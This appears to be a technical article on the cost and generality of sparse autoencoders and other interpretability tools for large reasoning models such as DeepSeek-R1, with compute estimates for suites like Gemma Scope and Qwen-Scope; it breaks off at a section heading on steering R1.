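# Scaling and generalising mechanistic interpretability for large reasoning models

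## Reasoning models, sparse autoencoders and the problem of scale

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks by finding the internal parts and steps that produce their behaviour. Much of the early work studied small language models that answered immediately. Since 2024, however, AI companies have built large reasoning models, which are language models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. The chain of thought for one problem, called a reasoning trace, can run to tens of thousands of words. The largest of these models have hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers do not yet know whether the older methods still work at this scale, or whether a discovery made in one model holds in the next.

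### What a language model computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that this process is additive. Each layer reads a token's running vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so earlier information stays available to later layers. This running vector is called the residual stream. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward (MLP) layers transform the information already there. The vector the model computes at one layer for one token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token, one token is added to the text, and the computation runs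 again.

*LIMINAL* (2025) lists DeepSeek-V3, the model on which the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, as having 61 layers and a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide. Recording the residual stream at every layer therefore produces about 437,000 numbers per token.

In a model like this one, a token does not meet all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block of a layer with many parallel blocks, the experts, and a small gate. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the output of such a layer as

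$$\text{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} G(x)_i \, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $G(x)_i$ is its weight from the gate. The weight is zero for all but a few experts, and those with weight zero need not run. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open model of this kind, runs two of eight experts per layer and so uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of 671 billion, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For Trinity Large, a more recent model, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give 13 billion of 400 billion.

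Mixture-of-experts models save computation but not memory, since every expert must still be held in memory, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 257 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer of DeepSeek-V3 and gives the total size of the model's parameters as about 1,250 gigabytes. A research group needs that much memory to record even one activation from the full model.

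### How reinforcement learning makes a reasoning model

Pre-training on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. To turn it into a reasoning model, developers commonly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots relied on a second neural network, the reward model, to estimate how much people would like an answer. The newer method puts a checking program in its place. The program compares a number with the known solution, say, or runs code against a set of tests. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training maximises the average of

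$$v(x,y) - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the checker's verdict, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy of it. The KL term measures how much the two models' output distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe such a training run in detail. They started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and required only a format: first the reasoning, then the answer, each between its own markers. For every question the model wrote 16 responses. A correct final answer earned a reward and so did the right format, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, then scored each response against the others in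 its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. A question that the model always or never solves gives no training signal.

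Over the run, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, although it was not rewarded for length, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The responses of this first model, R1-Zero, were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added rounds of supervised training on example responses and a second stage of reinforcement learning. They also trained smaller models to reproduce R1's reasoning, a process called distillation, and released these partly so that others could study how long chains of thought work.

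### Superposition

Reading a network neuron by neuron works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, mention a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

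*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in tiny networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features that share dimensions in this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along its neighbour's direction. A network can tolerate or filter out this interference as long as few features are active at once. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with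 the number of dimensions.

It is less certain how much of this holds for real language models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. The word "feature" also has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. One was the presence of a concept that people can understand, but this would exclude concepts that a model has and people lack. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. In practice, researchers use "feature" to mean the concept they think a direction represents.

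### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, it should be possible to learn that set from examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to do this. Researchers first run the model on a body of text and save its activations at a chosen layer, a step known as activation harvesting. The autoencoder then learns to reconstruct each saved activation using only a few active units, while the model's weights stay fixed.

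Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, set out the two main designs. In both, an encoder turns an activation $x$ of $d$ numbers into $n$ latents, with $n$ much larger than $d$. The older design computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds learned weights, the two $b$ terms are learned offsets and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

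$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the latent values and charges for them at the rate $\lambda$. A high $\lambda$ leaves few latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. The TopK design has no penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latents, sets all others to zero, and trains on the reconstruction loss alone:

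$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

A toy example illustrates both. Let $d = 2$ and $n = 3$, with every offset at zero and the same three directions in the encoder and decoder: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation is $x$ = (3.1, 3.9). The encoder takes its dot product with each direction and gets 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. With $k = 1$, TopK keeps only the third latent. The decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98). The squared error is 0.02, so one latent accounts for nearly the whole activation. If that latent is active mainly on passages about chess, researchers will call it a chess feature.

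An L1 penalty with $\lambda$ = 0.1 gives different losses for two reconstructions of the same activation. Using the first two latents together, at 3.1 and 3.9, leaves no error but adds a penalty of 0.70. Using the third alone leaves an error of 0.02 and adds a penalty of 0.50, for a total of 0.52, so training favours the sparser reconstruction. But the penalty also shrinks the third latent. Its best value is now 4.93 rather than 4.98, because lowering it slightly reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason for preferring TopK. They also found that TopK reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity, by a margin that widened as dictionaries grew.

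Many latents in large dictionaries also stop activating during training. These dead latents waste computation, which matters when computation is the bottleneck. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. Anthropic's earlier dictionary of 34 million latents had only 12 million live ones. The OpenAI group reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

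To judge whether a dictionary has caught what the model needs, researchers run the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They often report the result as loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the prediction loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss when the activation is set to zero. A perfect dictionary scores 100%. The measure overstates reconstruction quality, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pre-training compute.

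Even excellent reconstruction does not show that a dictionary is useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, using a single latent for each, and have no structure worth studying. A transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns to imitate a layer's computation rather than just reconstruct its activations.

### Probes, steering, patching and circuits

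Other tools, such as linear probes, do not need a dictionary. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label they choose, such as whether the answer in a reasoning trace is correct. Probes take little compute, but Sawant and Krejčí caution that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it.

Researchers use steering to test whether a model uses a particular direction in its activations. They add the direction to the activations while the model runs and observe the output. Adding a direction for politeness, for example, can change the style of a reply. If adding a supposed "doubt" direction doesn't change the text, the label is probably wrong.

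Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and checks how the prediction changes. In a standard example, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and is expected to predict "Mary". Researchers run the model again with different names, copy one activation from that second run into the first, and check whether "Mary" is still the most likely next word. If it isn't, the prediction depended on information in the activation they replaced. Each test requires another run of the model, so searching a large model thoroughly is slow.

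Patching is one of the main ways to find a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. For the Mary and John task, researchers found a circuit of 26 attention heads (separate units within attention layers) in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect the repeated name, others stop later heads from attending to it, and a last group copies the remaining name into the prediction.

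### The claim of Hu and colleagues

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, surveyed what mechanistic interpretability had found in reasoning models by January 2026. In Appendix B.2, on future research, they write that reasoning models are enormous in "training cost, inference length, and parameter count". This makes controlled experiments difficult, and "techniques like training SAEs become computationally prohibitive", which slows progress and makes results harder to reproduce. They also say that many findings "remain model-specific, failing to generalize across different architectures or training runs". They call for tools that need less compute and for frameworks that abstract from the details of one model, perhaps with the help of benchmarks for mechanistic generalisation. Appendix B.2 gives no figures and cites no study for either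 complaint.

Training compute, inference length and parameter count each limit interpretability research in a different way. Training compute puts the most informative experiments out of reach for most groups. R1-Zero's run took 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses. Testing whether a mechanism comes from one detail of the reward would mean repeating the run with that detail changed, which very few groups could do. Inference length multiplies the data to be analysed. R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per response for most of its training and 65,536 later on, and a response of 32,768 tokens produces 235 million activation values at a single layer. Gao and colleagues fed their models 64 tokens at a time, so their dictionaries were never trained on activations from deep inside a long argument. Parameter count sets the memory and computation needed for every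 run, whether to collect activations or to patch them.

OpenAI had a sparse autoencoder dictionary for GPT-4 in 2024, and Hu and colleagues themselves cite several studies that apply sparse autoencoders to reasoning models, so the work is possible. "Prohibitive" makes better sense as a claim about who can afford the work and how often, which depends on what a dictionary costs.

The complaint about model-specific findings conflicts with a hope that much of the field relies on. Sawant and Krejčí call it the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data should form similar circuits. One counterexample is Mamba, a language model with a recurrent architecture, which solves the Mary and John task differently from GPT-2. Findings can be fragile even within one model. When a model has to complete a span of years with a later year, the circuit that researchers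 detect changes substantially depending on whether their comparison prompt has a year ending in 01 or 00.

Scaling a tool is different from generalising a finding. A team might train a good dictionary on a model of 671 billion parameters without learning whether its features exist in any other model, while another might show that a mechanism recurs in a dozen small models without studying a large one. But if findings carried over reliably, researchers could apply results from a small model to a large one, and the cost of training dictionaries for the large one would matter much less.

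It is especially useful to test whether a dictionary trained on a base model also works on the reasoning model made from it, because one dictionary might serve for both. The survey by Hu and colleagues cites mixed evidence on how much reinforcement learning changes a model. In one study, base models caught up with their reasoning versions when allowed enough attempts per problem, which suggests that training mostly brings out existing abilities. Another study found that reinforcement learning led to solutions that the base model never produced.

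The eight cases that follow test both complaints, beginning with the price of a dictionary.

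## What dictionaries cost on GPT-4, Gemma and Qwen

Training a dictionary takes compute to run the model over text and collect activations, disk space to store them, and more compute to train the sparse autoencoder on them. Simple formulas estimate all three well, and the results are close to the figures Google DeepMind has published for its own dictionaries.

### The cost of one dictionary

To process one token, a model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum. With $P$ active parameters, that makes about $2P$ operations. Harvesting activations from $T$ tokens therefore costs

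$$C_{\text{harvest}} \approx 2PT$$

The formula includes only active parameters, so a mixture-of-experts model takes little compute to run for its size. The formula also leaves out the compute attention uses to compare tokens with each other, which is small for short texts.

With activations of width $d$ and $n$ latents, the encoder and the decoder of a sparse autoencoder have $d \times n$ weights each, so a forward pass takes $4dn$ operations per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many. Training on $T$ tokens costs

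$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 12\,d\,n\,T$$

Storing the activations of one site takes $d \times b \times T$ bytes, where $b$ is the number of bytes per number.

The two compute costs are equal when $2P = 12dn$, or

$$n = \frac{P}{6d}$$

The number of tokens cancels out. Below this number of latents, most of the compute goes into running the model rather than training the dictionary, and above it the reverse is true.

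For a model with 27 billion active parameters and activations 5,000 numbers wide, harvesting activations from 1 billion tokens of text takes $5.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Training a dictionary of 900,000 latents on those activations takes the same number of operations. A dictionary of 65,536 latents takes $3.9 \times 10^{18}$ operations to train, 7% as many as harvesting, while one of 16 million latents takes $9.6 \times 10^{20}$, about 18 times as many as harvesting. The activations fill 20 terabytes at four bytes per number, regardless of dictionary size.

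The large dictionary also needs a lot of memory to train. It has 160 billion weights, nearly six times as many as the model it is meant to explain. At four bytes each, they take up 640 gigabytes. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two more numbers for every weight, so the total is about 1.9 terabytes. Storing that much takes at least 24 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to check these formulas. It describes dictionaries that a Google DeepMind team trained for the company's open Gemma 2 models. One dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, with 131,072 latents, processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. The model's residual stream is 3,584 numbers wide, so the compute formula gives 23 trillion operations per batch.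 That is 52% of what the chips could do in that time at peak speed, and the paper reports 50.8%. For 8 billion tokens at one site, the storage formula gives 104 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes), and the paper reports about 100.

### Many dictionaries from one pass

One dictionary describes a single point in the model. To trace a circuit, researchers want dictionaries at every layer, and often at three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. A 27-billion-parameter model with 60 layers would then need 180 dictionaries. Training them with 65,536 latents each would take $7.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

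Running the model separately for each dictionary would add another $9.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations. But a single forward pass computes the activations at all 180 sites, so a team that saves them all only has to harvest once. This cuts the total from about $1.0 \times 10^{22}$ operations to $7.6 \times 10^{20}$, a nearly 14-fold reduction. Sharing also lowers the break-even point from 900,000 latents per dictionary to 5,000, so nearly all the compute in a full suite goes into the dictionaries. Storing the activations takes 3.6 petabytes of disk space, at 20 terabytes per site.

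For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind stored activations on disk instead of rerunning the model for each dictionary. It released more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity settings. Gemma 2 9B alone has 126 sites, so at about five versions per site, its dictionaries of 131,072 latents account for about 630 training runs. Rerunning the model to harvest activations for each of these would have taken about $9 \times 10^{22}$ operations, three times as many as training the dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They would generate activations during training if disk space were short, if the disks were slow, or if they knew every training setting in advance. Training one dictionary for the 9B model requires reading more than a gibibyte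 of activations per second, so the team had several training jobs share each stream of data from disk.

Sparse kernels reduce the compute needed for training. In a TopK dictionary with 32 active latents out of 16 million, the decoder only needs to add up 32 columns, and only the weights of those 32 latents need updating. Ordinary matrix multiplication also processes all the zeros, so Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines that skip them. The encoder must still compare each activation with every direction to find the 32 best matches. This takes $2dn$ of the original $12dn$ operations, so the saving can approach a factor of six. In the example above, training the 16-million-latent dictionary then takes $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, still three times as many as harvesting. Gao and colleagues say that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scale, where they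 split the dictionary into 512 parts.

### How cost grows with dictionary size

Gao and colleagues measured how much a larger dictionary improves the reconstruction. When they gave each dictionary the best size for a fixed amount of compute, the error fell as a power law of compute, although the smallest dictionaries were off the trend. They had doubts about this comparison, because larger dictionaries find it easier to reach a low error and researchers want good latents, not good reconstructions. They therefore also trained dictionaries until the error stopped falling. For GPT-4 they fitted

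$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

Here $L$ is the squared error as a share of the error from always guessing the average activation, and $k$ is the number of active latents. With 32 active latents, the law becomes

$$L(n) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

Doubling the number of latents reduces the first term by about 11%. The second term stays the same however large the dictionary gets. Gao and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that a dictionary can't compress.

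Larger dictionaries also need more text. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Compute therefore grows as $n^{1.65}$, so doubling the latents roughly triples it. Going from 65,536 latents to 16 million, an increase of about 240 times, takes about 36 times as many tokens and nearly 9,000 times the compute. According to the fitted law, the error would fall from 0.45 to 0.30.

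OpenAI did not have the compute to train its 16-million-latent dictionary to that point. It stopped after 40 billion tokens, so the 0.30 is an extrapolation. OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's activations. If they were 10,000 numbers wide, training on those tokens would have taken $7.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations with ordinary matrix multiplication and about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ with sparse kernels, not counting the operations needed to run GPT-4. When this dictionary's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, the model performed only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pre-training compute.

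Gao and colleagues found that, within the GPT-4 family, dictionaries for larger models needed more latents in total to reach the same error with the same number active. Their error also fell more slowly as latents were added. A dictionary size that works for a small model may therefore be too small for a frontier model.

Dead latents add to the compute needed for training, because in ordinary dense training each one uses as much as a live one. They made up most of Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The same team found that dictionaries learn concepts roughly in order of how often they appear in the data. This helps explain why widening a dictionary brings diminishing returns, since a wider dictionary has to find rarer concepts, which have fewer examples to learn from. A concept that appears once in 10 million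 tokens has only 100 examples in a billion tokens.

### What the public suites cover

Four public suites show what companies have trained at these prices. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024 and followed it in December 2025 with dictionaries for Gemma 3, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The Qwen team at Alibaba released *Qwen-Scope* (2026) in May 2026. A month later, another Alibaba group presented its own Qwen suite in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

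| Suite | Models | Where the dictionaries sit | Latents in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Every layer, three sites | 16,000 to 1 million |
| | Gemma 2 27B | Three of 46 layers, residual stream | 131,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | Every layer, three sites, plus transcoders | 16,000 to 1 million |
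| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Every layer, residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | Every layer, three sites | 16,000 and 65,000 for the 1.7B model |
| | Qwen3 8B | First nine layers, residual stream | |

Gemma Scope has the best-documented resource use. Lieberum and colleagues trained each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens, stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute for the whole suite. Training GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the suite took at least $6 \times 10^{22}$. Google DeepMind (2024) announced a compute figure of about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, which is nearly the same amount.

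The training formula shows where most of the compute went. The 630 runs with 131,072 latents on the 9B model took about $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Google DeepMind trained dictionaries with a million latents at only six layers across the 2B and 9B models. If each of those also came in five sparsity versions, they took another $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, more than half as much compute as the 131,072-latent dictionaries took at 126 sites. This explains why Google DeepMind made narrow dictionaries for every layer and wide ones for only a few.

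Gemma Scope 2 follows the same pattern, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at every layer but million-latent dictionaries at only four layers per model. Its main advance is dictionaries at every layer of Gemma 3 27B, where the earlier 27B model had them at three. McDougall and colleagues give no total for compute or storage. Endigest, a website that automatically summarises blog posts, reports about 110 petabytes of stored activations. This figure is second-hand but plausible, since activations for 8 billion tokens at four sites per layer would take up roughly 80 petabytes.

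McDougall and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders, which imitate all of a model's MLP layers at once. A latent can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one, and it needs separate decoder weights for each. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so its cross-layer transcoder needs 351 blocks of decoder weights, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders. Parameters and naive compute both grow with the square of the number of layers. Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B versions of Gemma 3, and saved time by starting from its existing single-layer dictionaries. According to the paper's introduction, sparse kernels reduced the growth in compute to roughly linear. According to an appendix, however, the team did not find it worthwhile to extend the kernels to JumpReLU, the design of all the released dictionaries, in which each latent has its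 own threshold and the number of active latents varies. Some models may have been trained with a fixed number of active latents and then converted to JumpReLU, a method the appendix also describes.

*Qwen-Scope* has 544 dictionaries. Its training details don't include token count, compute or storage. If each dictionary saw 1 billion tokens, dense training would take about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Even at 8 billion tokens each, the suite would take only about a fifth of the compute of Gemma Scope. It needs less because it covers one site per layer, with two dictionaries per site, and no dictionary has more than about 128,000 latents. Two of the seven models are mixture-of-experts models that use about 3 billion parameters per token, so running them also takes little compute.

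He and colleagues used 14 Nvidia H20-3e GPUs. They completed all three sites for the two smaller models, but for Qwen3-8B they had released only the first nine of its 36 layers, and only for the residual stream. They list the expense of training and evaluation among their limitations, even though they work at one of the world's largest technology companies and the model fits on a single GPU.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an independent test, on Wikipedia text, of a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 latents at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary left 23% of the variation in activations unexplained with about 38 latents active, and 19% with about 76. Wider dictionaries generally do better, but He and colleagues found that at the attention output of Qwen3-1.7B, dictionaries with 65,000 latents recovered the model's performance less reliably than those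 with 16,000 at the same sparsity. They suspect that the larger dictionaries split stable features into less consistent pieces.

### Extra latents can go to features already found

The scaling law for GPT-4 describes reconstruction error, so it doesn't show how many new features the extra latents find. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) argue in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that, in some conditions, extra latents could find very few.

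An ordinary feature is a single direction, and one latent is enough to represent it. But some features may be curved. Days of the week, for example, can lie around a circle. A dictionary can cover a circle with a few latents that each cover a wide arc, or with many that each cover a narrow one. Narrower arcs reduce the training loss a little, so a dictionary may use extra latents to divide a common curved feature more finely and leave out rarer features. Michaud and colleagues call curved features manifolds and this division tiling.

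Their model treats training as a budget problem. Feature $i$ appears with frequency $p_i$, and the dictionary gives it $n_i$ of its $N$ latents. The best dictionary minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$. Suppose frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on every feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation, one more latent would bring the same improvement wherever it went, which gives

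$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the loss on each feature levels off quickly and the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the commonest features keep a large share of the latents however many there are, and the number of features found grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds only about 5.4 times as many features. A single curved feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was curved and the others needed one latent each. A dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

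If real dictionaries behaved this way, learning each feature would take far more compute than the compute per latent suggests. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether they do, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of features. Their model also assumes that every latent belongs to one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces, neither of which holds exactly in practice. The best evidence against the problem is that when they trained dictionaries on toy shapes whose points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction, the loss levelled off early and no tiling occurred. Features in language models may well vary in strength like this.

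A scaling law can't settle the matter either. In this model, total loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ when dictionaries keep finding new features and as $N^{-\beta}$ when they mostly tile old ones. Both are power laws, so the smooth curve for GPT-4 fits either explanation. Researchers would have to examine the latents themselves, for instance by checking whether many point in almost the same direction.

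### Who can afford a dictionary

Whether dictionaries are too expensive to train depends mainly on how many a project needs and how wide they have to be. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), a small project, trained dictionaries for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B with the open-source library sparsify, mostly at its default settings. The dictionary for the 4B model has 26,624 latents.

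The table below compares the computation for several projects, assuming a GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. All rows except the last use 1 billion tokens and dense training, and include harvesting.

| Project | Operations | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary for Qwen3-4B, 26,624 latents | $8.8 \times 10^{18}$ | 6 hours |
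| One dictionary for a 27B model, 65,536 latents | $5.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 40 hours |
| 180 such dictionaries, sharing one harvest | $7.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 22 days |
| One dictionary for a 27B model, 16 million latents | $1.0 \times 10^{21}$ | 29 days |
| All of Gemma Scope | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | 5 years |

These figures are lower bounds because they leave out failed runs, tuning, slow disks and engineers' time. The times for the larger projects only measure the amount of computation, since the 16-million-latent dictionary wouldn't fit on one GPU. Still, the cost of a dictionary for one layer of a mid-sized model isn't prohibitive for a university group. A suite like Gemma Scope is beyond most such groups, partly because few of them have 20 pebibytes of fast storage.

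Even a full suite of dictionaries is a modest expense for the company that trained the model. A standard dense model with $L$ layers of width $d$ has $P \approx 12d^2L$ parameters, and pre-training it takes about $6P$ operations per token. For dense models, *Qwen-Scope* uses dictionaries with 16 times as many latents as the layer is wide. Training one of these per layer takes $12 \times d \times 16d \times L$ operations per token, or about $16P$. That is 2.7 times as many as pre-training, but the dictionaries need billions of tokens where pre-training needs trillions. With 8 billion tokens against 8 trillion, they take about 0.3% of the compute used for pre-training, whatever the size of the model. Gemma Scope took 15% because it used wider dictionaries, three sites per layer and several versions of each. The 0.3% would rise if larger models need a higher ratio of latents to width, as the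 GPT-4 results suggest.

The expense also recurs with every new model. Gemma Scope covered Gemma 2, and Google DeepMind had to train a new suite for Gemma 3, which it released nine months after the models. An outside group studying several model families would have to pay for a set of dictionaries for each family, unless dictionaries can be reused.

A billion tokens is only about 30,500 reasoning traces of 32,768 tokens each. Attention's comparisons between tokens take negligible compute in short texts, but in traces this long they would add about a third to the compute needed for harvesting from the 27B model with 60 layers. That is manageable, but the public suites were mostly trained on other kinds of text. Gemma Scope and *Qwen-Scope* used text similar to pre-training data, and He and colleagues used educational web pages. McDougall and colleagues adapted their dictionaries to the instruction-tuned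 Gemma 3 models with replies to ordinary chat prompts. Lieberum and colleagues tested theirs on sequences of 1,024 tokens and found that the reconstruction error in the residual stream kept rising with position, though more and more slowly. These results don't show how well such a dictionary works 20,000 tokens into a proof.

For the largest reasoning models, memory is a bigger obstacle than the number of operations. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so recording its activations on a billion tokens takes $7.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, only 37% more than for the 27B model. But all 671 billion parameters have to be in memory. Even at one byte each, they fill about 670 gigabytes, so recording activations takes at least nine 80-gigabyte GPUs, or seventeen at two bytes each.

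## Sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has trained sparse autoencoders on two of the largest open reasoning models. In 2025 it worked on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and in early 2026 it described similar work on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Goodfire released its R1 autoencoders publicly and reported some odd results from steering. Its account of the Kimi work is mostly about engineering and includes enough numbers to estimate the resources needed to harvest activations from a model this large.

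### The R1 dictionaries

Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) announced two sparse autoencoders for the full R1, rather than for one of the smaller models DeepSeek distilled from it. Goodfire called them the first public sparse autoencoders for a true reasoning model. It trained one on R1's activations on a custom reasoning dataset, which it also released, and the other on R1's activations on OpenR1-Math, a large public dataset of mathematical reasoning. Both cover the same single layer, number 37 of the model's 61 according to the file names, which is too little for tracing a circuit.

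Few researchers can run R1, so Goodfire also released databases that list the passages that activated each latent most strongly. A researcher without a GPU can look up a latent that Goodfire associates with backtracking, where the model abandons one approach and tries another, and judge whether the passages fit. The dictionaries are small enough to load on an ordinary processor, but computing latents for a new text, steering and patching all require R1's activations. Researchers can therefore use the databases to question a label, but not to test whether R1 uses the feature. There is a separate dispute over whether latents like the backtracking one represent reasoning or only the words that tend to accompany it.

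Goodfire called the dictionaries state-of-the-art but did not publish their reconstruction error, loss recovered, number of dead latents or number of training tokens, so nobody can compare them with Gemma Scope from the published information. Goodfire notes on the model card that one of the two files it first uploaded was the wrong one, and that it posted the correct version on 17 April. If Goodfire had published the expected reconstruction error, users could have caught the mistake in minutes.

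### Two surprises in steering R1

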